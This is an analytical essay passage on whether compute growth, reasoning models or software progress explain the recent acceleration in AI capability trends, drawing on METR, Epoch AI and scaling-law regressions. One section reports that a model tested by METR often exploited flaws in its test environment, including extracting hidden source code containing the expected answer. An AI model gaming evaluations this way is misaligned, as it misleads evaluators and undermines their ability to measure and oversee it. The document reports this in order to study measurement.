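Using the same elasticity, Whitfill and colleagues estimated how fast algorithms must have improved to account for the difference between compute growth and horizon growth. Their estimate of about 3.5-fold a year is in line with the earlier one by Ho and colleagues. But its 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so a very different earlier estimate would have agreed almost as well.

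### Whether compute grew fast enough

If the elasticity is near 1, compute must have grown about as fast as the horizon during the recent speedup, which can be tested by comparing the two growth rates.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon per year | Compute growth needed if elasticity is 1 | Compute growth needed if elasticity is 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 3.3× | 3.9× |
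| 4 months | 8× | 8× | about 10× |
| 89 days | 17× | 17× | about 25× |

The best public estimates are for OpenAI, which has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. From those figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A second method, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), uses cloud spending and implies 3.2-fold growth in 2025.

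Those totals include the compute that serves customers. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, and about $5 billion of that, or 74%, went to research and development. In 2025 the share was only about half. If capacity was divided in the same way as spending, research and development compute grew two- to threefold in 2025. OpenAI's accounts, as reported by TechSpot, give a slightly higher figure. Total research and development spending, including costs other than compute, rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, or about 2.5 times. If all of that spending had gone to chips, and chips became 30% more cost-effective, compute would have grown about 3.2 times.

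Anthropic's computing capacity probably grew faster. Epoch AI's central estimates are 209,000 H100-equivalents (units of one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million a year later, a 5.7-fold increase. Combining the far ends of the two uncertainty ranges gives a range of about 3-fold to 12-fold. Anthropic's compute could therefore conceivably have kept up with a four-month doubling (8-fold a year) for that one year, but even the upper end of the range is below 17-fold.

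Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier models at 4–5-fold a year, though with little data on closed models after early 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026.

These estimates fit the old seven-month doubling well, but not the faster one, unless the elasticity has changed. With compute growing fourfold a year, a four-month doubling requires an elasticity of 1.5, and an 89-day doubling requires 2.1. Someone who believes that compute explains everything could adopt one of those values, but would have to give up both the constant elasticity from which Whitfill and colleagues derived their result and the agreement with the Llama and Qwen estimate.

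Delays between buying compute and releasing models don't obviously explain the measured acceleration. If compute grows at a steady rate, shifting its curve by a year moves the line sideways without making it steeper. A burst of compute growth in 2023 could have affected later models, and Epoch AI's series can't rule this out because it begins only at the end of that year. Without such a burst, if the acceleration is real, something besides compute growth must have contributed to it.

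### What makes a match informative

Irregular curves are better evidence than smooth ones because they are less likely to match by accident. Suppose compute and the horizon each stop growing for one quarter in a six-year record. If the two are unrelated and every quarter is equally likely, the chance that the pauses coincide is 1 in 24. If each series has two pauses, the chance that both coincide is 1 in 276. METR's 14 models over about six years are too few to locate a one-quarter pause, but an index with many more models might make this test possible.

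A cause also has to come before its effect by a plausible delay. If models appear about two quarters after their training compute becomes available, the horizon should pause two quarters after compute does. The researcher has to choose that delay before comparing the trends, because trying four delays and keeping the best one raises the chance that a single pause will match by accident from 1 in 24 to 1 in 6.

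Another useful pattern is dose-response, where more of the cause goes with more of the effect. The Llama and Qwen check is a test for it within model families, and the same test can be applied to companies. Epoch AI's central estimates are that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold. If the elasticity is 1 and both companies split their compute the same way between research and serving customers, Anthropic's horizon should have grown by about a quarter more than OpenAI's. Current horizon estimates are too imprecise to detect a difference that small, but a developer whose compute stopped growing for two years would provide a much clearer test.

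Predictions made in advance are harder to adjust to fit the data. Whitfill and colleagues published theirs in November 2025, using OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that systems will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the elasticity falls with scale, as the curve in the Llama and Qwen data suggests, the delays get longer. For example, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

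Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, algorithmic progress depends on the same limited compute, so extra investment could help only by buying more compute.

Until about 2028 the model's forecast is close to a simple extrapolation of the old trend, so results that match the forecast before then would not count in the model's favour. The projected slowdown may also come later or be smaller than expected. *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* reports that OpenAI now plans to spend $665 billion on training and running its AI through 2030 and expects to use up more than twice as much cash as it previously forecast. A fair test would update the model's compute figures and keep its elasticity unchanged.

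The forecast also applies only if no software-only singularity occurs. If horizons kept growing quickly after compute growth slowed, a defender of the model could avoid refutation by saying that automated research was driving the growth. To prevent that, someone would have to specify now what evidence, other than the fast growth itself, would support that explanation.

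## Explaining a change of pace

Compute has probably grown too slowly to explain on its own why AI progress has sped up since 2024. Most people who have looked for another change around that time point to reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Researchers can compare the date of a bend in the trend with the dates of other events. To attribute the bend to reasoning models, they still need evidence that the trend did bend and that reasoning models caused it instead of just arriving at about the same time.

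### Whether the trend bent

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. One candidate used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

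A curve with more parameters usually fits the past better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured the error on models from the next six months. Then it moved the date forward by one model and repeated the process, which is called expanding-window validation.

The pair of lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models begins with a jump and then rises two to three times as steeply as the other line. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions when it used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only the models that set records. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, which means that progress on that benchmark did not accelerate.

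Epoch AI also dropped observations from the data to see whether a different curve would then fit best. On each of the first three measures, several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the pair of lines. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it sped up. This matters for attribution because a sudden break, unlike a smooth curve, suggests that a particular event caused the change.

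In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date of the break directly. It fitted two connected line segments to the scores of the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 break dates tested, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to check whether the bent line's extra parameters were justified. AIC measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter, and lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8, which gives an evidence ratio of e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2), or 13.5 to 1, in favour of the bend. But 17 points is a small sample, and the standard correction for small samples reduces the ratio to between 2 and 4, depending on how one counts the parameters.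 The bent line also had the lower AIC in 90% of resampled datasets. Combined with the other measures, this is fairly good evidence of acceleration, but it would not be enough alone.

The date is much less certain than the bend. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and this kind of search returns a date even when nothing happened on it. If capability followed y = t² for four years, the best-fitting pair of connected segments would meet at the two-year mark, and the second would be three times as steep as the first. The middle of Epoch AI's record is late 2023, well inside the interval, so smooth acceleration could have produced much the same result.

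### How measurement can create or hide a bend

The easiest way to make a trend appear to change pace is to choose a different starting date. On METR's original task suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had one of 6.4 minutes almost a year later. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 171 days measured from GPT-4, but every 115 days measured from Claude 3 Opus. The second rate looks like a large acceleration partly because the measurement starts after nearly a year of little growth. Someone who picks the starting date after seeing the chart is likely to start at the end of a flat stretch like this one.

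Counting only record-setting models can also distort the measured pace. A model that scores well by luck is more likely to set a record, and the more models there are near the frontier, the more luck tends to inflate the top score. Suppose each ECI score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The top score among two equally capable models will be 0.8 points too high on average, and the top score among ten will be 2.3 points too high. Going from two contenders to ten would add 1.5 points to the record without real progress. This is only about five weeks of growth at the recent rate, so it can't explain a slope that doubled.

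Errors in the length of long tasks are a more serious problem for the time horizon. METR acknowledged at the end of 2025 that it had too few tasks longer than two hours, and that most of its longer tasks had estimated human completion times instead of measured ones. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Errors in the estimated task times could greatly change the apparent doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes that November, which meant doubling every 115 days. If people needed only half the estimated time for the tasks behind the later figure, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be about 144 minutes and the doubling time would be 200 days, close to the old pace. The error could equally go the other way and hide some of the acceleration.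 The long-run slope is much less sensitive to such errors.

An acceleration can also be real but cover fewer skills than it seems to. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers. Developers use such tasks for reinforcement learning, and METR points out that any task a computer can grade could become a training task, so the tests and the training have grown more alike. Systems did get better at this kind of work, but progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

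Recently, the treatment of cheating has had a larger effect than any of these. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

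| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time since Claude Opus 4.6 (computed from release dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No growth |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 60 days |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Under 35 days |

The first row suggests progress had stalled for five months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos. The last row suggests explosive growth. The two rows differ by at least 4.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the 89-day rate.

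METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The model's ECI score of 161.1 is consistent with that judgment, since the record at the time was 162.5. This model's time horizon is not sound evidence that progress has changed pace. If newer models keep cheating more, the scoring rule will bias the recent end of the trend in one direction instead of just adding noise.

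### Whether reasoning models explain the timing

Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, and the whole 90% interval falls before that release. This timing doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the method required the two segments to meet and so couldn't represent a sudden jump.

The September 2026 update by Epoch AI drops the requirement that the lines meet and fits a separate line to each group of record-setting models. Reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the others gain 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. If we extend the steeper line backward, the two cross in February 2024. Forcing the lines to meet can therefore put an apparent bend several months before a real jump, so the April date is not good evidence against reasoning models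 as the cause.

The label is a weaker point. Epoch AI says its division isn't clean because three changes arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning in post-training, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute spent on each answer. The September update also assigns the label largely by date, counting every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. Any other change at about the same time would produce the same two lines.

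Expanding-window validation doesn't solve this problem. Each curve was fitted without the held-out scores, but the researchers chose the candidate curves in 2026, when they already knew that progress had sped up after o1. A forecaster in June 2024, when the validation for the ECI begins, would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

### Non-reasoning models from the same period

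Developers kept releasing models without long reasoning after September 2024, which makes it possible to separate a model's type from its release date. If the speedup had been general, these models should have improved faster too. The table compares them with reasoning models from about the same time, using the ECI scores in Epoch AI's September update. The last column extends the trend line for non-reasoning models to each model's release date.

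| Non-reasoning model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.8 | 133.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 134.4 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 137.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 141.8 | 135.6 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 137.5 | o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 |
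| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 138.1 |

The non-reasoning models stayed within about two points of the old trend, except for Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, which scored 140.6 against the trend's 137.9. The reasoning models rose further above it. The Qwen pair is the most useful comparison because Alibaba released both versions on the same day and at the same size, yet they differ by 5.7 points.

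These comparisons count against explanations that should have improved every new model, such as better data for the first stage of training. However, developers may have put their best work into reasoning models and let the others fall behind, which would exaggerate the gap between them. Some of the models classed as non-reasoning had also received some reasoning training, which would make the gap too small. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1.

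The time horizon results are less clear-cut. On METR's original suite, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes in February 2024, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 18.7 minutes in June, and its October version had 29.6. None of the three counts as a reasoning model, yet their horizons doubled every 107 days, about as fast as the later trend. The October version also had a longer horizon than o1-preview (22.2 minutes), although the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

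For software tasks, some of the acceleration may have begun before reasoning models existed. One possible reason is that Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks but had not yet trained its models to reason at length. In that case, reinforcement learning could still be a cause of the acceleration, but long reasoning would not have started it. Three models with wide error ranges can't establish this, but they are a good reason to treat reasoning and reinforcement learning as separate possible drivers.

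### WeirdML as a negative control

A negative control is a case where the supposed cause should have no effect. If progress sped up there too, something else must be responsible. WeirdML V2 looks like a candidate, because progress on it didn't speed up when the other measures did. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

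The result is suggestive, but using it this way has two problems. First, nobody predicted that WeirdML would be unaffected. A reasoning model can still reason at length before each of its five attempts, so if progress had sped up, people would probably have credited reasoning models for that as well. Second, we would also expect no speedup if developers had trained mainly for the other benchmarks, whether or not reasoning mattered.

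The data from before the supposed change also cover only about a year. Suppose six models span that year and scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% interval for the slope then extends about 10 points a year on either side of the estimate, so an increase from 6 to 14 points a year could easily go unnoticed.

A stronger control would use benchmarks chosen in advance because reasoning doesn't help on them. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on many benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning gave little benefit on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. If reasoning models caused the bend, progress should have kept its old pace on tests like these and sped up most on the benchmarks where reasoning models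 most outperform their counterparts.

### Separating better training from longer answers

If reasoning models caused the bend, at least two differences from their predecessors could explain it. They have had extra training, and they write far more before answering. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences in released models by comparing scores at the same number of output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), then raising that number.

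In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord separated gains due to training from gains due to longer answers by comparing two Anthropic models. He assumed that Anthropic had built Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the reasoning model's scores at several answer lengths and drew a line through them. The gap between this line and the older model's score, measured at the older model's answer length, gives the gain from training. The rest of the rise along the line comes from longer answers, which Ord calls inference scaling.

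| Benchmark | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5, competition mathematics | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, harder mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord acknowledges that a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, especially for the last benchmark, but says an S-shaped curve gives the same overall result. If Anthropic had improved the underlying model in other ways, the gain from reasoning training would be even smaller than he estimates.

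These shares depend on which change comes first, as with compute and the training recipe in the earlier example. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of answers up to 30 times as long, so longer answers might not have produced most of the gain without the training. Suppose the older model would have gained nothing on MATH Level 5 from writing 30 times as much. If the longer answers came first, training would get credit for all 34 points, and averaging the two orders would give longer answers 14 points, or 41%, instead of 82%. If the older model could have gained 10 points from extra compute, for example by trying each problem many times, the average would be 19 points, or 56%.

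More narrowly, Ord's figures do show how much of the improvement would disappear if people limited the new model to the old model's answer length. That matters for cost because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

Ho and Berg used the same pair of Claude models and got a different split. To estimate reasoning's compute-equivalent gain, they fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores within one model family. They found the compute at which the curve matched the reasoning model's score, then divided it by the non-reasoning model's pre-training compute. This gave OpenAI's o1 a gain of about 9 times over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and benchmarks, their central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

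For the Claude models, about half of this gain remained with extended thinking off. The researchers credited that half to training and the other half to longer reasoning. If the total gain is tenfold and the halves are equal on a logarithmic scale, each contributes a factor of about 3.2. But turning off extended thinking does not hold answer length fixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this, which is one reason he finds a smaller role for training. The two estimates also use different units, and a share of percentage points need not equal a share of log compute.

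Ho and Berg acknowledge other problems with the estimate of 10. They had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, they had few data points, and their curve does not account for other improvements in training methods. The estimate also applies to mathematics and science questions, where reasoning helps most.

### Longer answers or bigger tasks

Ord's comparison covers a single step, from a conventional model to an early reasoning model. The steeper slope depends on later generations of models, whose answers have also become longer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that total spending per task is the wrong measure. Longer tasks take more work for anyone, so he proposes comparing the cost of the AI system with the cost of a person doing the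 same task.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an AI system completes a one-hour task for $5. A newer system completes a four-hour task for $20. Spending has quadrupled but is still 5% of the human cost, so Greenblatt would not call the improvement inference scaling. If the newer system needed $80, spending would have risen to 20% of the human cost, and some of the gain would have come from spending more for the same amount of work.

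Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with some exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His essay uses invented data to show how to make the distinction, so it doesn't establish which kind of progress was more common. A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the essay suggested simply checking whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon.

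The existing cost data are not well suited to this. Ord replied that METR's cost curves for successive OpenAI models cross, so a newer model is cheaper at some time horizons and more expensive at others. Greenblatt answered that these curves show what happens when METR cuts a run off early, and that a system told it had a small budget might work differently and do better. Ord accepted the point.

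One comparison shows improvement that longer answers can't explain. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. The drop in tokens must have come from training, a better underlying model or something else that made each token more useful.

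### Whether a single invention can explain a steeper slope

A one-time tenfold gain would produce a jump in capability, but it would not keep the trend steeper afterward. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software progress multiplies that by 3 to 10, effective compute grows 13.5- to 45-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 7 to 11 months of ordinary progress. The 4.7-point jump in the ECI equals about 9 months of progress at the old rate. The match gives some support to the claim that reasoning caused the jump, but the range of 1 to 100 for the gain would have fit almost any jump from zero to nearly two years of progress.

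Only a cause that keeps growing can explain the steeper slope. Reasoning models improve by about 8 points a year more than the old trend. On the same assumptions, that would take another tenfold gain every six to nine months. Developers may have achieved this by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of training compute, so they could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total.

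If that is the explanation, the faster pace may not last. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. The estimate starts from a chart OpenAI published with o1, in which 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training compute, further increases of this size become impractical.

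Epoch AI replied to Ord that OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's compute axes and that the slopes are based on only a few points. Better methods could also raise the return on reinforcement learning. In one study at much smaller scales, scores rose with compute more than twice as fast under one training method as under another. Ord is probably right that the early scale-up can't continue at the same rate, but the figure of 10,000 is too uncertain to predict when the trend should slow.

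So far the ECI shows no slowdown. The steeper line, fitted to scores through June 2026, predicts a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Some of that excess may come from a change in method. Epoch AI fitted the line before it switched the index to a Bayesian model, which its *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026. A fair comparison would recalculate the earlier scores with the new method.

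## Regressions on past models

Regressions on past models include small models, older designs at new sizes, and large models that perform badly for their cost, as well as record-setting models. A trend line through only the record-setting models leaves out most releases. For a regression, a researcher collects each model's score, release date and estimated training compute, then fits an equation in which the score depends on compute and date. The date term covers everything that improved over time apart from compute, and researchers usually interpret it as software progress.

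### The augmented scaling law

The best-known example is the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which also produced the Shapley shares for compute and algorithms described earlier. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) from its size and the amount of training data. Their augmented version lets both inputs become more productive each year:

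L = E + A / (N × e^(g_N(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D(Y − Y₀)))^β

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. Here they stand for the following.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The model's loss on a test text |
| E | The loss that would remain with unlimited size and data |
| N, D | Number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and amount of training text |
| A, B | Constants for how much limited size and limited data add to the loss |
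| α, β | How quickly those two additions shrink as size and data grow |
| Y, Y₀ | The model's publication date and a reference date, in years |
| g_N, g_D | Yearly growth rates of the efficiency with which models use parameters and data |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so algorithmic progress raises effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D. If g_N were 0.2 and g_D were 0.8, effective compute would grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each year with no extra hardware. The compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8.3 months.

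Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 they evaluated themselves. Around 231 had all the necessary information. These models dated from 2012 to 2023, and their losses were measured on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. The researchers used at most three models from any paper, so that a paper reporting many similar models would not count too heavily.

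They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3). Like the Shapley shares, this estimate is now a historical result.

The choice of equation adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by predicting every model's loss from a fit to the other models. The ten best versions combined give a halving time of 7.8 months, but the interval widens to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or software progress of between 256-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Equations that predict held-out losses about equally well can therefore imply very different rates of software progress.

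The effect of an individual invention is even harder to measure this way. When the researchers added a term for the Transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They recommend using experiments to measure such effects.

### Why a good fit does not settle the split

An equation can fit the past closely and still leave the split between compute and software undetermined. Suppose a performance index rises 12-fold a year while training compute rises exactly fourfold a year, and suppose that

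index = S × C^e

where C is training compute, S is the contribution of software, and e is the elasticity of the index with respect to compute.

| Elasticity e | Yearly growth from compute | Yearly growth from software | Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4× | 3× | 3× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 6× | 36× |
| 0 | None | 12× | Undefined |

Every row predicts 12-fold growth each year, so they all fit the data equally well. More years of data would not help if compute stayed on the same schedule. When two explanatory variables move together, the data can't separate their effects, a problem statisticians call collinearity.

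The last column shows software progress as this field usually defines it, and it varies even more than the column before it. At an elasticity of 0.5, 36 times more compute would multiply the index by only 6. A software improvement that multiplies the index by 6 therefore counts as a 36-fold reduction in the compute needed.

Compute does not grow at a perfectly steady rate, so real data contain some information about e, though often not much. If the correlation between date and the logarithm of compute is 0.95, the standard error on e is 3.2 times what it would be with no correlation. Ho and colleagues list this correlation among the limitations of their study. When they left out Transformers, which roughly halved their data, the interval for the doubling time of effective compute ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time would mean algorithms had become worse.

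Variation within a year helps because it holds the date fixed. A model trained with 16 times the compute of another released in the same month should score 16 times as high on the index if e is 1, four times as high if e is 0.5, and no higher if e is 0. One such comparison could distinguish the three rows, provided the two models' algorithms and data were equally good. Later studies have tried different ways to satisfy that condition.

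### Three later designs

Ho and colleagues, in the Rosetta Stone paper of 2025, compared models within the same family. They wrote a model's capability score as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the model's software. Three generations of Meta's Llama models supplied k, because the models in each generation differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, the researchers calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

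This estimate is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations gave values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply yearly falls of 5-fold and 4-fold. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies about 20-fold. A smaller k means extra compute does less, so software must account for more of the rise. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different. The full range across the three generations was 1-fold to 50-fold.

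They also tried estimating k from all the models together, with and without the date in the regression.

| Source of k | Value of k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama families | 0.168 | 6× |
| All models, date left out | 0.22 | 2.7× to 3.5× |
| All models, date included | About 0.12 (computed from the published results) | 20× |

The middle estimate of software progress is too low because it comes from a regression without dates. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so without dates, the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of software. Including the date removes that error but brings back collinearity. The Llama comparison avoids both problems, but it relies on 12 models from one company.

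Mertens and colleagues used many more models and compared them within periods of nine months to a year. For each of their 809 models they converted the MMLU-Pro score, y, to log-odds and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Models from the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025) scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first (late 2022 to late 2023) with the same compute and type of developer. Since ten times as much compute adds 0.79, that gain is equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute. The authors call this gain shared algorithmic progress.

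The developer effects are meant to account for differences in software between companies. By this measure, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and the Chinese company DeepSeek only 2.3 times. But even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The developer effects therefore explain only part of the variation in quality.

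Mertens and colleagues also published coefficients for smaller samples, from which the same calculation gives very different results.

| Sample | Log-odds gained from tenfold compute | Implied shared progress, first to last period |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.47 | 51× |

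The estimates of 2.2 and 1.7 are not statistically distinguishable from 1, the value that would mean no progress. The estimate rises from 1.7 to 51 among the models with more compute because the period effect is about three times as large and the compute coefficient that divides it is less than half as large. The smaller coefficient alone would raise 1.7 only to about 3.6.

Oddly, the regression on the full sample also shows no shared progress after mid-2024. Shared progress had already reached 7.8-fold in the middle period and was 7.5-fold in the last. Turning 7.5 into a yearly rate would hide that. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because most of the 809 models are variants of just 211 base models.

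A third design measures how much time AI saves people at work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly gave each person one of 13 language models or no AI. The participants then did paid tasks such as revising a report or analysing test results.

Merali estimated algorithms' share of the gain by subtracting compute's contribution from the total. Log task time fell by 0.083 for each year later a model was released and, in a separate regression, by 0.061 for each tenfold increase in training compute. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it contributed 0.79 × 0.061, or 0.048 a year. Merali attributed the remaining 0.035 to algorithms. The paper's headline split is 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms, but its conclusion gives compute 58%, which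 matches 0.048 / 0.083.

Merali randomized which person used which model, so the people with better models should not have been more able to begin with. But the results are not experimental evidence about compute, because nobody randomized how much compute went into each model, and the 13 models differed in data, algorithms and training as well as compute.

The compute regression also leaves out the release date, so its estimate of compute's effect includes some of the effect of software progress over the same period. The date regression includes people who worked without AI, whom Merali treated as using a model from November 2022, while the compute regression includes only people with AI. Subtracting one result from the other therefore mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one.

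Even without these problems, the estimate would be too imprecise to use. The standard error on the compute effect is almost as large as the effect. If the yearly total were known exactly, the 95% interval for compute's share would still run from −52% to 168%. The experiment is fairly good evidence that newer models save people more time, but almost no evidence about how that gain splits between compute and algorithms.

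### Developers choose their compute

Comparing models of the same age gives a wrong answer if developers with more resources also tend to have better or worse software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out the error's possible size and direction.

In the augmented scaling law, software quality depends only on the date. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Whitfill adds a quality term, ε, for how much more or less efficiently a developer uses data than is usual for the date. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that data is the only limit on performance and that enough of it would bring the loss to zero. Then

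ln L = ln B − β ln D − βr(Y − Y₀) − βε

where r is the true growth rate of data efficiency. Nobody has measured ε, so the regression leaves it out. If ε is correlated with D, the estimate of β absorbs part of its effect.

Let c be the slope that relates ε to ln D after removing the trend in D over time. For example, c = 0.2 means that a developer with ten times the usual data for the date also uses data 10^0.2, or 1.6, times as efficiently. Let g be the yearly growth rate of datasets. Whitfill's results for large samples then simplify to

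estimated β = β(1 + c)

estimated r = (r − cg) / (1 + c)

Whitfill's theorem shows that the error in r has the opposite sign to c if datasets grow over time, more data and better software both lower the loss, and c is above −1. Suppose efficiency actually doubles each year while datasets triple. The regression would estimate that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year if c = 0.2 and 3.1-fold if c = −0.2.

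c could plausibly be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive. The researcher would then credit data with some of what good engineering achieved and underestimate software progress. But better algorithms can also make a large dataset unnecessary. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic can beat xAI with a modest dataset because its algorithms are better. If Anthropic only wants the leading model, it has no reason to collect more data. Good software would then be associated with small datasets, making c negative, and the researcher would overestimate software progress.

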